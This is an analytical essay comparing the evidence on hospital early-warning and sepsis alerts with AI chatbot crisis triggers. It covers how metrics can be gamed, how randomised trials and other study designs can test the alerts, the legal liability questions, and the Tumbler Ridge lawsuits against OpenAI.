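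Suppose a hospital gives 100 patients a sepsis code. It treats 60 of them on time, and 20 die. It then starts using the code for 50 milder cases that it would previously have recorded as ordinary infections. Of these 50, it treats 45 on time, as it would have before, and 2 die. The recorded rate of timely treatment rises from 60% to 70% and the recorded death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, even though no patient has received better care.

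Comparing diagnosis codes with a separate measure of the illness can show whether coding habits have changed. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at Lausanne University Hospital that gave doctors a standard procedure for suspected sepsis and access to data on their own performance. Among stays that involved a participating ward, the share with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% to 4.48%. The share classified as sepsis by an algorithm, applied afterwards to the clinical records, barely changed, from 9.23% to 9.24%. The code did not become significantly more common on other wards.

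The rise probably reflected better record-keeping, since experts at the hospital had found that 17% of the confirmed sepsis cases they reviewed had no sepsis code. But anyone who relied on the codes would have thought that sepsis was spreading. Despraz and colleagues measured deaths among the patients the algorithm flagged, so extra codes for mild cases could not lower the death rate. The algorithm is still an imperfect measure, because it was trained on the programme's own cases and detected only 27% of confirmed sepsis cases in a test on one ward.

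AI companies have even more freedom because they choose both the trigger and the figures they publish about it. The table lists measures that a company could improve without helping any users.

| Measure | How to improve it without helping anyone | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | Lower the threshold, so that more families hear about users who are fine | Share of alerts that recipients found justified |
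| Share of cases reviewed within an hour | Raise the threshold, so that fewer cases reach reviewers | Estimated number of missed cases |
| Referrals to the police | Refer weaker cases | Share in which police found independent evidence of a plan |
| Helplines shown | Show one whenever a user sounds sad | Share of users who then contact someone |

Review time is the easiest of these measures to misread. If 100 serious cases arrive and reviewers get to 70 within an hour, the company meets its target in 70% of cases. If it then raises the threshold so that only 75 of those cases reach the queue, the same 70 reviews put it at 93%. Nobody gets help sooner, and the 25 people whose cases no longer reach the queue get none. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has met its one-hour target this way, but the public could not tell from the review time alone.

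A survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives a reason to distrust counts of how often a chatbot offers helplines, too. Of the participants whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, 98% approved of the suggestion. Yet people who received such suggestions more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The survey relied on memory and can't show cause and effect, but its results are a reason for companies to count what users do next as well as what the chatbot offers.

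### Checks that are harder to game

The most useful check is an *independent sample*, chosen and measured by someone with no stake in the result. A hospital could send a visiting nurse to count the breaths of randomly chosen patients a few minutes after the ward's own reading. A chatbot company needs a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate missed cases. It could let outside clinicians draw and read that sample under the same privacy rules as its own reviewers.

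An *audit near the threshold* can help to separate gaming from habit. Both would produce too many totals just below 7, so the hospital should do more than count 6s and 7s. It should take patients whose breathing rate the visiting nurse measured at 21 to 24, and check how often the ward wrote 20 or less, which removes 2 points from the score. It can then compare patients whose other readings add up to 5 or 6, who need those 2 points to trigger the emergency call, with patients whose other readings add up to 7 or 8, who are due the call anyway. The error is probably habit if it is equally common in both groups, but staff may be avoiding the call if it is more common in the first. Overwork would probably make the error more common in the second group, whose patients are sicker and take up more of a nurse's time.

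A company could test whether workload affects its reviewers' decisions by comparing how often they dismiss cases with the same score at midnight, when the queue is long, and at ten in the morning. A much higher dismissal rate at midnight would show that it does. The company should also record the date of every threshold change, so that an auditor can see whether faster reviews began on the day it raised a threshold.

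If a company publishes several measures together, it is harder for it to improve its figures by moving the threshold, because faster reviews would appear beside more missed cases. The company could still make all the figures look better by narrowing its definition of a crisis, so it should publish that definition in advance and recalculate earlier results whenever the definition changes.

*Seeded test accounts* check the whole chain from the first message to the alert. Outside testers would run them without telling the company which accounts they were. The testers would need to open the accounts months ahead and use them for ordinary tasks, so that they look like real users' accounts and avoid the dispute over recently linked accounts that followed the October 2026 test. Some testers should play people who are grieving or writing a crime novel, so that the test also counts false alarms. If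 40 of 50 accounts simulating a crisis produced an alert, the estimated sensitivity would be 80% (95% confidence interval about 66% to 90%).

Each scripted crisis takes up reviewers' time that a real user may need, so testers should run only a few and avoid the busiest hours. Scripted crises may also be more explicit than real ones, which would make the trigger look better than it is.

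## Whether alerts improve outcomes

Even an accurate, up-to-date score that nobody games helps patients only if it leads staff to do something they would not otherwise have done, and that action works. Pospíšil and colleagues found that early warning scores are good at predicting death over the next day or two, but that their effect on patients is uncertain. One review they read reported fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced scores, but it relied mostly on non-randomised studies. Randomised studies showed no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care and no consistent reduction in cardiac arrests.

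Suppose a score flags 60% of the patients who would otherwise die, staff change treatment for 30% of those flagged, and the change saves 20% of those patients. The hospital then prevents 3.6% of the deaths (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2). Flagging 90% of the patients who would otherwise die would raise this to 5.4%. If the score still flagged 60% but staff changed treatment for 90% of those flagged, the hospital would prevent 10.8%.

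### Five randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns alerts by chance, so the groups with and without them should be similar at the start. Researchers often randomise whole wards or hospitals, because a nurse who gets alerts about some patients may also watch the others more closely.

The MERIT trial, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005), tested teams that treat deteriorating ward patients in Australian hospitals. EPOCH (2018) tested an early warning score for children. *Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis* (Downing, Rolnick and colleagues, 2019) tested a sepsis alert at Stanford. SCREEN, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), tested one in Saudi Arabia. The fifth trial tested CONCERN, the score based on nurses' charting patterns. Its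 results appeared in a preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), and then in Nature Medicine in 2025.

| Trial | Units randomised | Deaths | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT | 23 hospitals | Unexpected deaths: 1.06 per 1,000 patients with teams, 1.18 without (no clear difference) | No clear difference in cardiac arrests or unplanned intensive care |
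| EPOCH | 21 hospitals | 1.93 per 1,000 discharges with the score, 1.56 without (no difference after adjustment) | Fewer serious deteriorations |
| Stanford | 1,123 patients | No difference at 30 days | No clear improvement in sepsis treatment |
| SCREEN | 45 wards | 15% lower risk after adjustment | More fluids, kidney replacement therapy and *C. difficile* infections |
| CONCERN | 74 wards and intensive care units | 0.55% with the score, 0.95% without | More unplanned transfers to intensive care |

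The first two results are compatible with a wide range of effects. MERIT's main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions. According to *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?*, this outcome occurred in 5.31 per 1,000 patients with the teams and 5.86 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 to 1.9 more. The teams could therefore have prevented up to two-fifths of these events or increased them by up to a third.

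EPOCH included 144,539 discharges, but its confidence interval for the odds of death ranged from 39% lower to 69% higher. A commentator quoted in HCPLive's *Bedside Pediatric Early Warning System Does Not Reduce All-Cause Mortality* suggests there may have been too few deaths to show a difference. The score did reduce serious deteriorations, from 0.84 to 0.50 per 1,000 patient-days.

The Stanford alert failed at an earlier step, because it didn't clearly change what doctors did. Patients in the alert group were no more likely to receive the recommended volume of fluids. One possible reason is that the alert used doctors' orders as an input, so it may often have flagged problems they already suspected. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a similar result from a trial by Scott and colleagues, who switched on a septic-shock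 alert at different sites in random order. The rate of early treatment was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it.

### How far to trust the two trials with fewer deaths

SCREEN used a *stepped-wedge* design. The alert first ran silently on all 45 wards, then every two months the researchers made it visible on five more wards, chosen at random, until every ward had it. Unlike the Stanford alert, this one changed treatment. Within 12 hours of an alert, doctors were 2.17 times as likely to order intravenous fluids and 1.30 times as likely to test lactate when staff could see it.

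Visible alerts also had drawbacks. They increased emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped, new use of machines that replace kidney function, and infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotics. But they reduced infections with drug-resistant bacteria and the use of drugs that raise blood pressure. Patients with false alerts may have had some of the harms with no chance of a benefit, so a trial that counted only deaths would have made the alerts look better than they were.

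The main weakness of a stepped-wedge trial is that the periods with alerts come later on average. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, when COVID-19 changed both the patients and their care. The alert triggered for 17.6% of patients while it was hidden from staff and 14.6% once it was visible. Staff see an alert only after it triggers, so making it visible can hardly explain the drop, and patients in the later periods were probably somewhat less ill. Arabi and colleagues adjusted their results, but their 15% estimate depends on how well they separated the effect of the alert from the effect of time.

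CONCERN reported the largest benefit. Its software put a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, which doctors and nurses could see when they logged in. The hospitals did not change their rules for responding to deteriorating patients. Among 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower on units with the score, and stays were about 9% shorter. NEJM Journal Watch estimates that the score prevented one death for every 250 patients.

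Some of this difference may come from how Rossetti and colleagues counted deaths. In the preprint, they counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. If a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there, the death did not count. Unplanned transfers were 25% more likely among patients monitored with the score, so more deaths in that group could have gone uncounted.

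The trial's raw numbers limit how much this could matter. At the usual-care rates, the 33,024 stays in the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers as first events. The group actually had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would account for less than half of the difference of 133 deaths. Transfers could account for more if the score had also prevented some among less ill patients.

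A second problem, which is harder to check, is that the researchers excluded patients who received an order not to attempt resuscitation before their first serious event. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order earlier with a dying patient, who would then be excluded from the CONCERN group, while a similar patient in the comparison group would still be counted. Such orders rose from 99 to 135 after two British ward areas introduced automatic notifications (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*).

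Rossetti and colleagues also switched from comparing units to comparing patients, because patients moved between units. They assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The change was reasonable, but a one-third reduction in deaths from an icon that required no response is surprising enough that another group should repeat the trial before hospitals rely on it.

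### Patients just above and below a threshold

A hospital that can't randomise may be able to use its own threshold instead. At Stanford, the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100, sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor at 65. A patient who scores 64.9 is almost the same as one who scores 65.1, but only the second gets an alert. If outcomes change suddenly at 65, the alert is the likely cause. In symbols, with outcome Y and score X,

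effect at the threshold = average Y just above X = 65 − average Y just below it

Gallo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity* design. They fitted a line on each side of the alert threshold of 65, using 963 patients who scored within 7 points of it, and measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. Alerts reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The estimated death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with alerts, with an interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher.

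The researchers also looked for signs that something other than the alert had caused the gap. Scores did not bunch on one side of 65, and patients' ages and other illnesses did not change abruptly there. Outcomes also did not jump at 65 in records from patients whose scores no clinician had seen. These checks make the result more credible than a simple comparison of patients with and without alerts.

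The estimate is fragile, though. When Gallo and colleagues included patients who scored more than 9 points from the threshold, its confidence interval contained zero. The estimate also applies only to patients who score near 65, so it doesn't show what an alert does for someone who scores 90. Rapid response calls depend on staff decisions as well as the patient's condition. A nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may see no need to call the team, so fewer calls don't necessarily mean healthier patients.

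Gallo and colleagues counted a transfer to intensive care as a bad outcome and reported fewer escalations as a success. Rossetti and colleagues found more transfers and interpreted them as earlier rescue. Either interpretation can be right, but researchers who choose one after seeing the data can present either a rise or a fall as a success. A chatbot company would face the same choice with emergency department visits, which rise if alerts lead people to get help sooner and fall if alerts prevent crises.

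### Before-and-after studies

The most common study design compares a hospital's results before and after it introduces a system. *A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* found that cardiac arrests fell from 63 to 22 and deaths from 302 to 222. MERIT, a randomised trial of the same kind of team, found no clear benefit. The first hospital may have had a better team, but a before-and-after comparison also can't separate the team's effect from other improvements over the same period.

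Hospitals tend to change several things at once. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* found that 11 studies had combined screening (checking every patient for signs of sepsis) with other changes, most often a new treatment protocol. The effect of screening in those studies can't be separated from the effect of the other changes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 22 studies, only one of them randomised. The pooled risk of death was 19% lower with alerts, but pooling makes an estimate more precise without removing a bias that most of the studies share.

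Patients can also differ between the periods before and after alerts begin. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that 11 New Jersey hospitals began sending alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index to rapid response teams. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% reduction in the odds of death, or 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore came from differences in risk that the hospitals could measure. The size of any differences they couldn't measure is unknown.

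Introducing a system at several hospitals on different dates gives better protection, provided that there is enough time when some hospitals have it and others don't. Kaiser Permanente's evaluation, which found fewer deaths, could compare hospitals with and without the programme in the same months. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) had less of this overlap. It covered 164,761 admissions to three Korean hospitals and evaluated DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less common with the software, and deaths in hospital were 15% less common.

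The old and new arrangements overlapped only briefly at the hospitals, so the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. When Kim and colleagues matched patients by hospital and year, the reduction in deaths remained, but the reduction in arrests was no longer statistically significant. Patients did not get critical care or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner after an alert, although earlier treatment is the obvious way for an alert to prevent an arrest.

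The software in the trial does not appear to have prevented the worst arrests. Arrests that ended in death or severe brain damage occurred in 63 of 70,933 admissions before it was introduced and 85 of 93,828 after, or about 9 per 10,000 in both periods. Only arrests from which patients recovered well became less common. These counts are small and unadjusted, and patients in the later period were slightly sicker, so they don't rule out a benefit. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

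A before-and-after study is more convincing when it includes wards that never get the system. In the Lausanne sepsis programme, mortality among patients with probable sepsis fell from 22.2% to 17.8% in stays that involved a participating ward, and Despraz and colleagues found no such fall on other wards. The programme sent no live alerts, so any improvement it caused came from its standard procedure and feedback to doctors.

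### Why grouping patients by the response misleads

The best-known result in favour of AI sepsis alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. Clinicians who received an alert had to open it and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they got antibiotics. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, report that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

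Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it shows how patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly differed from the others, not how patients with TREWS differed from patients without it. A clinician can confirm sepsis quickly when the signs are clear and the ward is calm. A patient with several illnesses and confusing symptoms may wait longer for confirmation and be more likely to die even with prompt treatment.

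An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 1,000 patients with alerts, 500 have clear signs and a 10% risk of death, and 500 have unclear signs and a 20% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the unclear ones, and confirmation has no effect.

| | Clear signs | Unclear signs | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed quickly** | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
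| **Not confirmed quickly** | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

Quick confirmation appears to reduce deaths by 4.2 percentage points, more than in the TREWS study, even though it had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones, such as how puzzling a patient looked. The error could also make quick confirmation look less effective than it is, since doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first.

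In *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri (2026) calls the TREWS result encouraging but says it shows an association and does not prove that the alerts saved lives. Taj and colleagues rated the TREWS study's risk of bias as serious, the worst rating among the three non-randomised studies in their review.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Korean study of DeepCARS, has this problem and another one. It followed 2,906 admissions with an alert at one hospital in 2023. Patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours formed the "guided" group, and the rest formed the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the guided group and 2.07% of the usual care group, and deaths in 1.70% and 2.74%.

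To count in the guided group, a patient had to stay stable long enough for someone to respond to the alert. Suppose 1,000 patients have an alert, staff respond to half of those who are still stable after 12 hours, and the response has no effect. Forty patients have a cardiac arrest, 20 of them in the first 12 hours. Those 20 count as "usual care" because nobody had responded yet. The other 980 patients split evenly into two groups of 490, with 10 arrests in each. The guided group then has 10 arrests among 490 patients (2.0%), and the usual-care group has 30 among 510 (5.9%). Statisticians call this distortion *immortal time bias*. It would be smaller in the Korean study if staff usually responded within minutes, or if the researchers counted treatment of the arrest itself as a response.

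The time of the alert may also have affected the comparison. The hospital's rapid response team worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, so patients who deteriorated at night or on a Sunday were probably less likely to get a response and also had fewer staff around them. Park and colleagues adjusted for the day of admission but not for the time of the alert. However, the guided patients had higher risk scores when the alert went off, which should have made their results worse. The study can't show which influence was stronger. Some of the researchers worked for VUNO, as in the later study. Park and colleagues registered the trial in November 2024, almost a year after it ended.

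Studies can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who reached the threshold, whatever staff did next, with similar people whose alerts were not sent. An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If teenagers whose parents responded to a notification did better than those whose parents ignored it, the difference might only reflect the benefit of having attentive parents, rather than any effect of the notification.

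### What the helpful systems had in common

The trials suggest four conditions for an alert to help, although none of them varied these conditions on purpose.

*A defined response* has the best support. SCREEN's alert changed treatment and deaths fell, while the Stanford alert changed neither. In a randomised study by Tarabichi and colleagues (described by Taj and colleagues), a sepsis alert also went to a pharmacist, who could help get antibiotics to the patient. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 versus 22.5 days). In the Vanderbilt trial, a passive warning about suicide risk had no visible effect on what clinicians did. CONCERN is the exception, because its trial found a benefit even though it also relied on a passive icon. Its users may have responded well without instructions, or the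 trial may have overestimated the benefit.

*Spare capacity* is plausible but has weaker support. Kaiser's programme had remote nurses and response teams, but many hospitals benefited less from similar teams. The three Korean hospitals in the later DeepCARS study had no rapid response team and added no staff. If the study's results are right, an alert can help even where resources are short.

*A treatable condition* matters because a correct warning helps only if someone can change what follows. Taj and colleagues include two Taiwanese trials of software that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In one, the software warned doctors about patients with a high risk of death, and 3.6% of all patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% without the warnings. In the other, the software found more patients with weak hearts, but deaths within 30 days did not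 change. Treatment for a weak heart may take longer than that to prevent a death.

Taj and colleagues are cautious about the first trial because the benefit was concentrated in high-risk patients. That pattern arguably makes the result more believable, since the other patients got no warning that could have helped them.

The fourth condition is *time to act*. Rossetti and colleagues report that CONCERN can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other systems. An alert helps much less when staff already act quickly. In a Thai emergency department, an AI sepsis alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

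A message to a friend about suicidal statements only partly meets these conditions. The friend may have days to act but has no defined task beyond checking in. Whether the danger is "treatable" depends on what help the friend can offer or find.

### Acting on a high risk of suicide

The closest clinical counterpart to a user-risk trigger is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced in 2017. Every month, a statistical model uses health records to identify the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator passes their names to clinicians, who review each veteran's care and contact them. Like a chatbot's trigger, the programme starts with a prediction, but the person who follows up is a clinician who already has the patient's records.

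In 2021, McCarthy and colleagues compared flagged veterans with others whose risk was just below the cut-off, before and after the programme began. Flagged veterans attended more outpatient appointments, were more likely to have a safety plan, and had fewer recorded suicide attempts. The researchers did not find a reduction in deaths from suicide. The study was not randomised, but its comparison group makes it stronger than a simple before-and-after study.

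A safety plan is a short written list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to call. In 2018, Stanley and colleagues compared emergency departments for American veterans that offered these plans and follow-up phone calls with others that did not. Patients who got the plans and calls had a little over half as much suicidal behaviour in the next six months. The researchers did not randomise the departments, so other differences in care may explain part of the gap. A trained person also called these patients repeatedly, whereas a trusted contact gets one message and a link to advice.

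Even a gentle offer of help can do harm. In a trial that Simon and colleagues published in 2022, nearly 19,000 American outpatients who reported frequent suicidal thoughts received usual care, an offer of care management or an offer of online training in coping skills. The offer of care management made no clear difference to self-harm over 18 months, but the rate of self-harm was about 29% higher among those offered the online training than among those who received usual care. This is evidence against assuming that an inexpensive online intervention is harmless, and the calculation in favour of a low threshold for helpline messages relied on that assumption. The trial doesn't show that helpline banners are dangerous, because a banner is a different intervention from a training course.

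### How to test a chatbot's alerts

OpenAI has published descriptions of its alerts, a count of police referrals and a few individual cases. None of these compares users who set off an alert with similar users who did not. A good trial would test whether a change whose effects are still uncertain, such as a lower threshold, a more detailed notification or an extension of Trusted Contact to a new country, does more good than harm. Everyone in the trial would keep the protections they already have.

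The company would first run the new trigger silently, recording which users it would have flagged without sending anyone the new alert. These records would help the company estimate the number of alerts and hire enough reviewers, and would identify the users whom researchers should later compare. SCREEN used its silent period in the same way. Reviewers who read the silent cases would need the same kind of rule for immediate danger as those who read random samples of unflagged conversations.

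The next option is a *staggered rollout*, in which regions get the alert in an order drawn by lot. Suppose hospital treatment for self-harm falls from 50 to 40 per 10,000 participating users in a region that has the alert, and from 50 to 45 in one that is still waiting. In a before-and-after study, the alert would appear to have prevented 10 cases per 10,000 users, but the drop in the waiting region suggests that 5 of those would have disappeared anyway. This comparison works only if both regions would have changed by the same amount without the alert. News of an arrest or a lawsuit could distort it by changing what users write in regions without the alert.

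Regions also provide less information than their populations suggest, because people in the same region have similar health services and habits. In a simple comparison of regions, researchers divide the number of users by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of users per region and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 regions of 50,000 users and a ρ of only 0.0005, the divisor is about 26, so a million users are worth about 38,000 independently chosen ones. More regions help much more than more users in each.

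*Randomising individuals near the threshold* avoids this problem. The company would choose a range of scores just below its threshold in which experts disagree about whether an alert is worthwhile, then send the extra alerts suggested earlier for a random half of the cases in that range. The researchers should use each user's first score in the range, because an alert can change what the user writes later.

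The company could also compare users just above and below an existing threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did. If human reviewers decide when to notify someone, crossing the threshold only raises the chance of a notification. The effect of a notification is then the jump in the outcome at the threshold divided by the jump in that chance. For example, suppose reviewers notify someone for 20% of users just above the threshold and for none just below. If the share of users who see a professional rises by 2 percentage points at the threshold, each notification raises the chance of seeing one by 2 / 0.2, or 10 percentage points.

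That calculation assumes that crossing the threshold affects users only through the notification. Trusted Contact does not meet this assumption, because ChatGPT first warns users that it may contact someone, and a reviewer then decides whether it will. The warning alone might lead a user to call a friend or stop writing. Researchers could still measure the combined effect of the warning, review and notification, and the company needs to know that effect before it expands the system.

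### Outcomes, health records and stopping rules

Before a trial of alerts, researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure and state whether a rise or a fall in each would count as an improvement. The outcomes should include harms, such as detention, police visits, family conflict and users who stop confiding in anyone. Surveys can measure contact with friends and professionals, but users in the worst condition are the least likely to answer. Hospital and death records can include users who don't respond.

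To use those records, the researchers need users' consent before the trial assigns anyone to a group. Adults could consent while setting up a trusted contact. The company could then send names and group assignments to a university, which would match them with health records and publish only totals. The company would never see anyone's medical history, and the researchers would not need the chats. Teenagers and a parent should both consent, although the trial would then miss teenagers who most fear their parents' reaction. Adults who consent are probably less worried about disclosure than those who refuse, so the trial could underestimate how many people alerts drive away.

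A committee independent of the company should be able to stop the trial. Veeva's *Study of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Severe Sepsis Early Warning Alert* says that Stanford's researchers would stop their sepsis trial early if the groups differed significantly by more than 10%, and the hospital would then adopt the better approach for everyone. Repeated checks need a stricter threshold, because five tests at the usual 5% significance level give about a 14% chance of a false finding. The committee could reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare a benefit.

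Kshatri recommends that hospitals decide in advance who receives an alert, what that person should do, and what alert burden would lead them to pause the system. A chatbot company could likewise pause a trial if reviews took longer than a set time, since late alerts would harm participants and make the system look less useful than it could be.

### Why deaths can't be the only outcome

Suicide is the event that these alerts most need to prevent, but it is too rare to be the only measure. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% standard, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

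n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with the outcome in the two groups. The table assumes that alerts change each outcome by a fifth. The starting rates are invented.

| Outcome within a year | Without alerts | With alerts | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 0.1% | 0.08% | 352,000 |
| Hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
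| Contact with a professional | 20% | 24% | 1,700 |

Even a company with a billion users might struggle to find 704,000 people for the first row, because each must have shown signs of risk, have someone the company can notify, and agree to the use of their health records. If one in ten users who met the first two conditions agreed, the company would have to invite seven million of them.

Human review means a trial needs even more people. If reviewers notified someone for only a fifth of the users in the alert group, and notifications prevented a fifth of the deaths among them, the group's death rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.096%. The trial would then need about 9.6 million people in each group. Excluding users whom reviewers dismissed would make the results look better but would repeat the error in the TREWS comparison.

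Hospital treatment for self-harm is a more practical main outcome because it is serious, appears in records and needs a trial of about 35,000 people. A trial measuring contact with a professional would need far fewer people, but more contact doesn't always mean less self-harm. The researchers should still count every death, since an unexpected excess could justify stopping the trial, and they could later combine data on deaths from several trials.

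Police referrals are too few for a trial, even of less rare outcomes. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI makes about 800 a year. If a trial referred 400 users and left 400 unreferred, and 5% of the unreferred users went on to commit violence, it could reliably detect an effect only if the rate among referred users was about 1.5% or lower. No one could justify withholding a report about a threat that reviewers consider imminent and credible, either. Outsiders would instead have to follow up every referral. They would learn how often referrals led to unnecessary detention, but could only estimate how many attacks the referrals had prevented.

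## Whether triggers shift legal responsibility

An alert gives its recipient a chance to help and creates a record that the institution warned someone. If the patient or user then dies, a hospital or AI company could argue that the fault lies with the nurse, parent or police officer who failed to act. A trigger could therefore protect the institution legally even if it helped nobody. But the record can also hurt the institution, because it shows when the software detected the danger.

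### Alerts as evidence in hospital cases

Electronic record systems log when an alert appeared, who opened it and what that person did next, and patients' lawyers can usually obtain the log. Suppose a patient dies of sepsis after a nurse dismissed an alert. The jury learns of that alert but may never hear about the false alerts that the nurse rightly dismissed that week. At the University of Michigan, 88% of the hospital stays with an alert from Epic's first sepsis model did not involve sepsis, so dismissing an alert was not careless in itself. But a nurse can use that defence only if the hospital has measured how often its alerts are right.

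In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI tool's findings affect mock jurors' views of liability. Participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the bleed, compared with half if the tool had missed it too. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the tool's flags were wrong. An ignored alert therefore seems to shift blame towards the person who ignored it, at least among people reading a short description of a case.

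Shifting responsibility to the person who receives an alert doesn't usually free the hospital from liability, because American employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. The hospital gains more if the recipient is a doctor it doesn't employ, which is common in the United States. The software vendor may gain the most. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) describes contracts that made hospitals and clinicians responsible for errors in the vendor's software, even errors the vendor knew about. The vendors reasoned that trained clinicians should catch the software's mistakes before they affect patients.

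Fear of lawsuits can also keep bad alerts switched on. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems Could Be Modified to Reduce 'Alert Fatigue'*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2011) explain that vendors limit how far hospitals can change drug warnings because a patient might sue over a removed warning. A patient harmed because a doctor was tired of alerts has no missing warning to point to. Kesselheim and colleagues think the fear of lawsuits is exaggerated and that a shorter, better-chosen list of warnings would carry little legal risk.

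Their conclusion comes from general principles of product liability and research on alerts, not from court verdicts. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found only about 50 American court decisions on physical injuries involving software, and few of those concerned anything like modern AI. Many malpractice cases also settle, leaving no published reasoning. Most of what lawyers say about liability for clinical alerts is therefore based on argument rather than case law, and a hospital that keeps or removes an alert for legal reasons is largely guessing.

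### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers read the conversations, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

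In April, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, apologised in a local newspaper for the company's failure to tell the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Later that month, seven families of people killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. Thirty more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier said they did so after OpenAI walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, and by November there were 41 suits.

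No court has tested the facts yet, and the two sides agree on only some of them.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Software flagged the account and people then reviewed it | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| OpenAI banned the account without telling the police | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| The shooter used a second account | OpenAI acknowledges this, and says it found out only after the shooting |
| Reviewers saw a credible threat and urged a referral | Plaintiffs allege this |
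| The public relations side of the company overruled them | Plaintiffs allege this and OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI kept quiet to hide how much violent talk there was on ChatGPT | Plaintiffs allege this and OpenAI denies that public relations played any part |
| One call to the police could have prevented the attack | British Columbia alleges this |

The fourth claim matters most. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports the allegation that two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, adds the claim that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, or someone under him overruled them. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but lack direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's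 chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision. The statement Bond quotes denies any political or public relations motive but leaves open whether a reviewer had recommended a referral.

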